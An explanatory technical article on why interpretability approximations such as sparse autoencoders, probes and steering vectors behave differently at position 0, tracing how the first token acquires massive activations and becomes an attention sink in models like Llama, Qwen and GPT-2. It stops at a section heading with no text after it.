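# Why interpretability approximations fail at the first tokens of a sequence

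## What the methods approximate, and why position 0 differs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by studying its activations. In a language model, these are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each token, or piece of text. Nobody can read these vectors directly, so much of the researchers' work replaces them with something simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from a few learned directions. A probe reduces it to the answer to one question, and a steering vector represents a whole behaviour as one direction that researchers can add to it.

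Researchers usually fit and score these approximations on activations pooled from all positions in the text. In most models, though, the activation at the first position is far larger than any ordinary one and plays a different role in the computation. The approximations can be badly wrong there, but whether they are *most* wrong there depends on how one measures the error.

### Tokens, the residual stream and RMSNorm

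A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the language model processes these as a sequence. Positions in the sequence are numbered from zero, so position 0 is the first position, whatever token is there.

The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

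The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Suppose that in the middle of some model, an ordinary token's residual stream has norm 100 and the first token's has norm 3,000. These figures are illustrative, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found a gap of this kind in GPT-2 small, where first-position norms were more than ten times the others except near the input and at the final layer.

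Most current models rescale the residual stream before each block uses it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined for a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2},$$

where $g_i$ is a learned gain for each coordinate. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number multiplies the RMS by the same number, so the output does not change. (GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean but cancels scale in the same way.) Leaving the gains aside, every output has length $\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 coordinates that is 64, both for the token of norm 100 and for the token of norm 3,000.

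The blocks therefore use only the direction of the residual stream, but its length determines how far a given change turns that direction. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, derive that a small change $\delta$ to $x$ moves the normalised vector by about $\delta_\perp/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $x$. The part along $x$ has no effect. In the example, adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to each token turns the ordinary token's direction by about 11 degrees and the first token's by about 0.4 degrees.

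### Attention and the causal mask

An attention block contains many heads. At each position $i$, a head computes three vectors from the normalised residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the keys at the positions it may use and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{w\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_w/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j .$$

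This way of turning scores into weights is called the softmax. The weights at each position always add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful. The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which prevents a position from using later tokens, since a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it.

Position 0 can attend only to itself, so the sum in the denominator has a single term and $\alpha_{00}=1$ whatever the score. Later positions can divide their attention, position 1 between two tokens and position 500 among 501. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out that the whole attention block at position 0 therefore reduces to one fixed linear map, identical for every prompt, and that early feed-forward blocks amplify the result into very large values.

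The activation at position 0 therefore depends, at every layer, only on the token there and not on the rest of the text. If a model always starts with the same special token, this activation is the same vector for every text. But position 0 is also the only position that every other position can attend to, so a change to its activation can reach every later prediction.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

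Researchers noticed the first token's unusual attention pattern before its unusual size. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the attention pattern back to 2019 papers that described "null attention" and "no-op" patterns in earlier transformers. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to make models handle endless conversations by storing only the most recent tokens, and found that the model broke down as soon as the initial tokens dropped out of memory. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when the first four tokens replaced four of the recent ones. It was 5.60 when line breaks were used in place of those first four tokens, so their location mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao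 and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks, because they collect a large share of attention whatever they mean. By April 2026, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had surveyed more than 200 studies of attention sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) made these values a subject of study in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their loose criterion, still in use, counts a single coordinate of the residual stream as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In one Llama-2-7B example, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, they were 7,100 and 0.3. Very few coordinates are this large, but two values the size of Llama-2-7B's largest, 2,622 and 1,547, would alone give a token a norm of about 3,040.

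A massive activation occurs in a particular coordinate at particular tokens, whereas an outlier feature, as earlier work on model compression used the term, is a coordinate with large values across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. The term "outlier dimension" covers both.

### Four things people call the first token

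The phrase "first token" causes much confusion in this literature because it can mean a position, a symbol, a short stretch of text or a piece of output.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested each token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at position 0. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

The BOS token is a special marker that some tokenizers put at the beginning of a sequence. Llama and Mistral models use one at position 0, and Qwen and Pythia models do not. Peng and colleagues removed it and measured the share of attention heads that still gave position 0 more than 0.3 of their attention. The share fell only from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, but from 87.5% to 1.9% in Mistral-7B. Attention to position 0 therefore depends mostly on the position itself in the Llama model and almost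 entirely on the BOS token in the Mistral model. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, which soon leaves the first token behind. The BOS token's effect can also depend on where it appears. According to *House of Cards* (2024), it triggers massive activations in Llama-2-7B at the start of a sequence, but not in the middle or at the end, after the first punctuation mark.

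The streaming method of Xiao and colleagues keeps the first four tokens, though in their tests most of the benefit came from the first. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight, while Falcon-7B gained nothing from a second. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models come to rely on several tokens when their training texts have no consistent opening token. Llama-2's developers added the start-of-text marker before they cut the text into chunks, so a more or less random token usually stood at position 0 in training.

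An early position is neither necessary nor sufficient for a token to have massive activations. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the starting token. In Llama-2-7B, they also found them at the first full stop or line break, wherever it falls, and in Mistral-7B at other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of" as well. Excluding position 0 from an analysis therefore removes all massive activations in some models but only some of them in others. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that excluding position 0 stops a single direction from dominating the activations of Llama-3.1-8B but not those of Qwen-2.5-7B.

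The model computes the first token it *generates* from the final-layer vector at the last position of the prompt, and that token takes the next position. Unless the prompt is empty, the generated token is therefore not at position 0, and there is no particular reason to expect its vector to have a large norm. For the prompt "The cat sat", with one token per word, the positions are as follows.

| | Llama, with BOS token | Qwen, without BOS token |
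|---|---|---|
| Token at position 0 | the BOS token | "The" |
| Position of "The" | 1 | 0 |
| Position whose vector predicts the first generated token | 3 | 2 |
| Position of the first generated token | 4 | 3 |

### What the three methods do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to copy activations through a bottleneck. In the basic version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

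$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, so that most features stay at zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4.

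A probe is much smaller. Researchers fit a classifier to distinguish activations from texts that have some property from activations from texts that don't. A typical probe computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, it takes very little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Researchers still have to choose which positions supply the activations and how to combine them, and they may or may not include position 0.

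A steering vector changes the model's behaviour instead of reading its state. One common recipe takes the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that do not. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation $x$ with $x+cv$, where $v$ is the vector and $c$ sets its strength. This can work because, as Elhage and colleagues describe, anything added to the residual stream remains available to all later layers until one of them removes it. The method is approximate because the experimenter assumes that the same addition has roughly the same effect wherever it is made.

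### Two measures of error, and a puzzle

For SAEs the usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan write as

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Zero is a perfect copy, and one is no better than always predicting the mean.

A low FVU does not guarantee that the SAE has kept what the model uses. A more direct test is to put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts the text. The rise is the splice loss:

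$$\Delta L=\mathbb{E}\!\left[-\log p_{x\to\hat{x}}(t_{i+1}\mid t_0,\dots,t_i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[-\log p(t_{i+1}\mid t_0,\dots,t_i)\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability the intact model gives to the actual next token and $p_{x\to\hat x}$ is the probability after the replacement. Two choices hide in this formula: at which positions the experimenter replaces the activation, and over which predictions the average runs. An experimenter who replaces position 0 alone and counts only the predictions at later positions is measuring how much the rest of the text depended on it.

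The two measures diverge at position 0. Gao and colleagues found that first positions in GPT-2 small were "egregiously easy to reconstruct" by relative error, but that replacing the activations with their reconstructions gave significantly worse prediction loss there than at other positions. This seems to be partly because the first token's activation is so much larger. In the running example, an error of length 30 is 9% of an ordinary token's squared norm but 0.01% of the first token's. A squared error of 1% at position 0 is a vector of length 300, three times as long as an ordinary activation.

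But arithmetic cannot fully explain the easy copying, because Gao and colleagues scaled all activations to the same length before computing the errors. A likelier reason is that the vector at position 0 points in nearly the same direction every time, and a dictionary can easily reproduce a nearly constant vector. Peng and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, even without the BOS token, the vectors at position 0 pointed in almost the same direction for all inputs after two layers. Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries always contained a feature for the first position, and its typical strength there was between 14.6 and 14.8.

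Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component at position 0 contributes little to the prediction at that position and is mainly used by attention at later positions. If so, a reconstruction can score almost perfectly at position 0 and still distort a vector that attention at every later token relies on.

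## How the first token acquires massive activations

The vector for the token at position 0 enters the network about as long as any other, but a few layers later it is many times longer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the fullest account of this growth. At position 0, the early attention blocks apply a fixed linear map, which turns the vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify. The residual stream then carries the enlarged values through the middle layers, until blocks near the output cancel them. Other researchers' experiments support some of these steps better than others.

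### Step-up and step-down blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest coordinates of the residual stream through Llama and Qwen models. These coordinates jump within the first few layers, stay nearly level through the middle of the network and drop back near the end. The blocks that cause the jump are called step-up blocks, and those that cause the drop are called step-down blocks. The table numbers attention and feed-forward blocks in a single sequence starting from 1, so attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers.

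| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block here is a feed-forward block. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer.

The large values stay in the residual stream until a later block subtracts them, so the blocks in between don't have to maintain them. These middle blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates. In the running example, if a step-up block raises the first token's norm from about 100 to 3,000, each middle block changes those coordinates by only about 3 to 30. A step-down block then outputs values of roughly the same size as the step-up block's, but with the opposite sign. *Understanding the Importance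 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports the role of the residual stream by showing that, without residual connections, massive activations still appear in early layers but mostly fail to propagate.

The step-up block seems to depend on the model, not the prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions, mathematics problems and open-ended text, ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token always developed massive activations at layer 7, which they call the massive emergence layer. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the jump occurred at the same layer of a Qwen3 model for all 50 of their prompts, although the layer where the attention sink formed varied by prompt.

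Researchers don't always agree on the layer where the first token acquires massive activations. Shi and colleagues identified layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but Peng and colleagues found a large norm and a nearly fixed direction in the same model after only two layers. Different criteria may explain the difference, because the first token's norm in Llama 3.1 grows over several layers instead of peaking at once.

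Accounts of the end of the network differ somewhat. Shi and colleagues report that the first token develops massive activations again in the last two layers, but don't explain why. A block must output about −3,000 to cancel a value of 3,000, so they may have observed the same cancellation in the block's output.

### One linear map for every prompt

Each head at position 0 simply passes on the token's own value. If $h_0$ is the normalised vector there, the whole attention block computes

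$$\mathrm{Attn}(h_0)=\sum_{\text{heads } m} W_O^{(m)}W_V^{(m)}h_0 = M h_0,$$

where $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the matrices that produce a head's values and write its output back to the residual stream. The matrix $M$ contains only trained weights.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that $M$ consistently moves the first token towards the direction that triggers the step-up block. Because $M$ is a fixed map, it can do this for different tokens only if their vectors already share a component that $M$ preserves, or if $M$ stretches one output direction much more than the others. Peng and colleagues give some evidence of a shared component. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the vectors at position 0 already point in a relatively stable direction after the first layer, before any strong amplification.

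### The quadratic amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a type of feed-forward block called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the input. Let $h$ be the normalised input, with $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$. (The learned gains of the normalisation can go into the weights that follow, which leaves the result unchanged.) Neuron $i$ computes a gate $a_i\cdot h$ and a second number $b_i\cdot h$, and coordinate $k$ of the block's output is

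$$y_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_i\cdot h)\,(b_i\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The SiLU function barely changes large positive numbers (5 becomes 4.97) and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it left the gates of massively activated tokens nearly unchanged. Without it, every term in the sum is a product of two linear functions of $h$, so the output is quadratic:

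$$y_k\approx h^{\top}S_k h=\sum_j \lambda_{kj}\,(s_{kj}\cdot h)^2 .$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix built from the block's weights, and $\lambda_{kj}$ and $s_{kj}$ are its eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors. For most output coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the few that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector is nearly the same in each case. If $s$ is this shared trigger direction and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, then

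$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

With $d=4{,}096$, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.9 produces an output of about $3{,}318\,\lambda_k$, while a token with cosine 0.1 produces about $41\,\lambda_k$. The first output is 81 times the second, whereas a linear block would give a ratio of 9. If the better-aligned token receives a value of 3,000 in some coordinate, the other receives 37, which is hardly noticeable in a vector of norm 100.

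The formula also explains why the extreme coordinates rise together. They share one trigger, and the ratio between any two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues, regardless of which token triggers them. The tokens that trigger them therefore point in nearly the same direction after the step-up block, even if they pointed in different directions before it.

Shi and colleagues give the normalisation step a larger role. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm produces a much longer vector for the first token than for others, because the first token's large coordinates coincide with large learned gains. This is mostly compatible with the quadratic formula, which already includes the gains in $\lambda_k$ and $s$. Removing this normalisation made the massive activation much smaller, but it was still present throughout the network. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still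 appeared in the middle layers but faded later. Other blocks can therefore produce some of the effect, so attributing it to a single layer is slightly too strong.

### One channel or one direction?

In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues objected in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that SiLU rarely leaves the gates unchanged. They compared the vectors of gates before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. If SiLU had no effect, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. By their standard, the assumption that SiLU leaves the gates unchanged is roughly right in only one model, Llama-2-7B, where the values were 0.97 and 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16.

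This is less damaging than it sounds, because the comparison covers thousands of neurons and only a few of them produce the massive activation. A neuron with a negative gate lowers the similarity between the lists but contributes almost nothing to the output. The important question is whether SiLU changes the gates of the few neurons that produce the massive activation.

Mao and colleagues propose an alternative that is also quadratic. They let one input coordinate, or channel, take a large value $x$ while the others stay fixed. Each neuron's gate and second number then grow in proportion to $x$, and SiLU passes the positive gates and removes the negative ones. The output approaches $x^2y^*$, where $y^*$ is a fixed vector that depends on the weights. This is the same formula as before if the trigger direction $s$ lies mostly along one coordinate axis, except that SiLU produces different outputs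 for $+x$ and $-x$, while a pure square would produce the same output for both.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the channel is number 894. In one random sequence, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. To test whether the channel matters by itself, Mao and colleagues fed the step-up block random vectors and moved the largest number in each vector into channel 894. Massive activations appeared, but not when the same number went into channel 0 or channel 1742. The researchers found a corresponding channel in each of the other five models, though in some the trigger is a large negative value.

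They then changed the value of channel 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. It normally received 89%. The share fell to about 46% when the channel was set to −7.5 or lower, and at −25 the massive activations were gone. It stayed near 89% at every value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes the values of all four ordinary tokens in the example. So the first token can apparently attract attention without an unusual value in this channel, and the rest of its vector must contribute. The result fits a trigger direction with a large component along channel 894 better than a trigger that depends on that channel alone.

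The competing accounts agree on part of the mechanism. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the second layer of Llama-2-7B for neurons with unusually large input weights and identified neuron 7890. It activates strongly on the first token and barely on later ones, and its output goes mainly to a few coordinates. Mao and colleagues started from the gating channel instead and found the same neuron and one other.

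### Position or token identity?

If position alone triggers this process, almost any token should develop massive activations when it comes first. The vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues supports this. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed them. The effect was weakest in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, but even in the 7B version, 149,587 of 152,064 tokens did. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from little-used scripts. Their embeddings were still close to their random starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

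Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token can attend only to itself. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in RMSNorm, so normalisation makes them unusually long. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this leads many early heads to give most of a full stop's attention to the full stop itself, whatever comes before it. Its attention output is then close to what it would be at position 0, and it triggers the same amplification. However, this explanation would apply to every full stop in a text, and in Llama-2-7B only the first one develops massive activations.

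In many models the BOS token is always at position 0, which makes the effect of the token hard to separate from the effect of its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated the two by swapping the BOS token with the sixteenth token of each text. They scored each position by the share of attention heads that gave it more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Llama-2-7B, the ordinary token now in first place still scored 92%, and the BOS token in sixteenth place scored 76%, up from almost nothing for the token previously there. In Mistral-7B, the new first token scored only 17%, down from 98%, while the displaced BOS token scored 64%. Either position or token identity can therefore be enough to attract this attention in Llama-2-7B, while Mistral-7B again depends mostly on the BOS token.

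Kiya and colleagues also observed massive activations at the displaced BOS token in Llama-2-7B. *House of Cards* found none when it tested a displaced BOS token, perhaps because the punctuation mark before that token had already developed extreme activations.

Position might also act through the model's position encoding. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This rotation cannot directly cause the massive activation at position 0, because the token there has an attention weight of 1 on itself at any angle and RoPE does not rotate the values. The rotation could still affect how much later tokens attend to position 0, so Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In a separate experiment, they left the encoding unchanged and forced the sixteenth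 token to attend only to itself. Both experiments used texts without a BOS token, and the table gives the share of heads above the threshold.

| Model | First token, normal | First token, altered rotation | Sixteenth token, normal | Sixteenth token, forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
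| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Altering the rotation of the first token's key made little difference, except in Mistral, which had hardly any sink to begin with. Because the test covers only that key, it does not rule out every effect of RoPE. Forcing a token to attend to itself created a new sink in every model, though a weak one in Mistral, and raised the token's norm. Doing this in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the effect, while doing it in middle or late layers produced essentially none. This is strong causal evidence for the first step of the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and it places that step before the amplifier, as the account requires.

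### What isolation changes

A token that attends only to itself differs from other tokens in that its attention weights are concentrated in one place and its output contains only one token's value. Kiya and colleagues separated these two properties using sequences that repeat a single token. The weights in such a sequence can spread over many positions, but an average of identical values is still that value. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position in these sequences. Inserting a different token near the start mostly stopped them from that position on. Massive activations therefore seem to depend on the unmixed value rather than the concentrated attention, at least in the three of five models where this pattern was clear.

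*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same link in Llama-2 by starting from repeated tokens, which attract as much attention as a normal first token. Switching off a small set of neurons reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, so both depend on the same mechanism.

Why should an unmixed value have a special effect on the next block? Peng and colleagues offer a simple geometric model. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and share a component of size $\alpha$ along one direction, while the rest of each vector points in a random direction. If a token takes an average of these with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the result is

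$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

At position 0, the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and equal weights on ten tokens, the random parts partly cancel in the average. The squared length is $0.25+0.75\times0.1=0.325$, so the length is about 0.57. Peng and colleagues measured the output of the first attention block in Llama-3.1-8B and found the predicted decline, from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64. They argue that the feed-forward blocks detect this difference in length.

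But length alone is unlikely to be the signal. Positions 0 and 1 differ in length by only 6%, yet a token that becomes extreme at position 0 rarely does so at position 1. Li and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-2-7B by multiplying the attention output of the token at position 10 by a constant. This made the output longer, but no sink formed. When they multiplied only its difference from the average output, the token became a strong sink.

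Li and colleagues describe variance as the important quantity. When they fed the model random token sequences, the attention output in an early layer varied much more from sequence to sequence at position 0 than at later positions. But variance is a property of many sequences, and a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time, so its output cannot depend directly on that statistic. In any single run, their successful intervention changes the vector's distance and direction from an average one. On this reading, the variance account is close to that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which mixing pulls later tokens towards the average, while the first token keeps enough of its own value to set off the amplifier.

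### GPT-2 uses a different signal

The explanation from isolation does not apply to every model. Instead of using RoPE, GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the input. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 0 into a few extreme coordinates. They ran ten interventions on the 124-million-parameter model with 300 short texts, and measured the average attention to position 0 from tokens in the second half of each text.

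Attention to the first token was normally 0.563. Setting that token's embedding to zero and keeping only its position vector left attention at 0.561, so the token's identity hardly mattered. Instead replacing the position vector with the one for the next position reduced attention to 0.017, even though the first token could still attend only to itself. This isolation is therefore not enough to produce the usual sink in GPT-2, whereas it creates new sinks in the models that Kiya and colleagues tested.

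The later layers respond to the extreme coordinates that the feed-forward block produces, not to the original position vector. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed position signals of the first two positions at the block's output, attention to position 0 fell to 0.035. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 0.557.

### Massive activations without the amplifier

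Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which parts of a model's design massive activations depend on by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part at a time. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GELU, an older feed-forward design. The quadratic derivation doesn't apply to GELU, whose neurons do not multiply two projections. The largest activation was 688 when a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks. In these two models, the large values accumulated over many layers. The quadratic amplifier explains how Llama and Qwen models produce the jump in one or two blocks, but networks without it can still develop massive activations.

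Limiting what each block can add to the residual stream has a larger effect. An extra RMSNorm at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520, and a variant that also changed the normalisation of queries and keys cut it to 92. Both models predicted text at least as well as the standard design, with perplexities of 9.8 and 10.0 against 10.1. Turning off weight decay, the usual training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly increased perplexity to 10.4. Extreme values at the first token are therefore a product of common design choices.

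## How the first token becomes an attention sink, and what the sink does

RMSNorm removes differences in length, so the middle layers receive only the direction of the first token's massive vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this direction is nearly the same for every first token, so attention heads have a fixed target in every prompt.

### From a massive vector to a constant key

In the Llama-2-7B example, the two largest coordinates were 2,622 and 1,547. Suppose the first token's other 4,094 coordinates together have length 100, the same as an ordinary token's vector. The whole vector then has length 3,046, and RMSNorm shrinks it to 64. The two large coordinates become 55.1 and 32.5, while the others fall to about 0.03 each, compared with about 1 for a typical coordinate of an ordinary token after normalisation. The first token's normalised vector is therefore close to zero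 in every coordinate except those two.

First tokens differ from one another mostly in the coordinates that shrink. Two first tokens with the same two large values would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 even if their other coordinates were unrelated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B after the step-up block.

A head computes its key by multiplying the normalised vector by a matrix $W_K$. Since only two coordinates matter, the first token's key is

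$$k_0 \approx 55.1\,w_a + 32.5\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of $W_K$ for those coordinates. Training fixes these columns, so the key barely changes from prompt to prompt. It also lies in a space of at most two dimensions, although a head in these models has 128. In a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the other keys. In other heads they lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text.

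The first token's keys attract attention because of their direction, not their length. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that these keys in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than the average key but at a much smaller angle to the queries. For example, a key half as long as the others, with a cosine of 0.6 to the query, scores three times as high as an ordinary key with a cosine of 0.1.

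If sinks need a separate region of the key space, heads with few dimensions should have trouble forming them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this in their 7-billion-parameter training runs. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. Increasing the head dimension from 8 to 128 raised the ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Larger heads also make the model more powerful, so they ran a second series with the total size fixed. The ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256.

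### Attention that does almost nothing

The softmax turns a moderate advantage in score into a large share of attention. If 1,000 ordinary keys have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 8, the sink receives

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+1000\,e^{0}}=\frac{2981}{3981}\approx 75\% .$$

Each ordinary token receives 0.025% of the attention. If one of them had a score of 10, it would receive 85% and the sink would fall to 11%. The sink therefore works like a threshold, and tokens that score well below the sink have little effect. The threshold weakens in longer texts. With 10,000 ordinary tokens at score 0, the same sink receives only 23% and would need a score of 10.3 to receive 75% again.

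In the first case, the head's output is $0.75\,v_0+0.25\,\bar v$, where $v_0$ is the sink's value vector and $\bar v$ is the average of the others. Without the sink, it would be $\bar v$. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. If $v_0$ is close to zero, the sink cuts the head's output to about a quarter, and a sink with 99% of the attention would cut it to about a hundredth. The residual stream then passes through the attention block almost unchanged. RMSNorm also makes a small $v_0$ easy to learn, because small weights on two coordinates are enough to make $v_0$ small for any first token.

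The most common explanation of sinks is that a head must assign its attention somewhere, and the sink receives whatever isn't useful elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token had the smallest value vector of all the tokens and the apostrophe had the largest.

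Induction heads behave similarly. When a token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found three induction heads in GPT-2 that gave the BOS token between 79% and 97% of their attention on ordinary text. On random sequences repeated twice, induction heads moved 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching tokens during the second copy.

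Gu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the requirement that the weights add up to one. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and counted the heads with a sink on the first token, again using a threshold of 0.3. With the usual softmax, 18.2% of heads had one. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, only 0.4% did, and the massive activations disappeared too. When they made the sigmoid scores add up to one, the share rose to 30.2%. In a model with a billion parameters, the independent sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

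A head that gives one token a large share of its attention isn't necessarily idle, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a two-layer model trained on a toy task in which one token holds information that all the others need. Both layers gave that token more than 90% of their attention, so it looked like a sink, but its value vector carried information. Interventions on the two layers had very different effects, which could not be seen from the attention pattern alone. To tell an idle head from one that broadcasts information, a researcher has to measure the value vectors as well.

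### A learned bias

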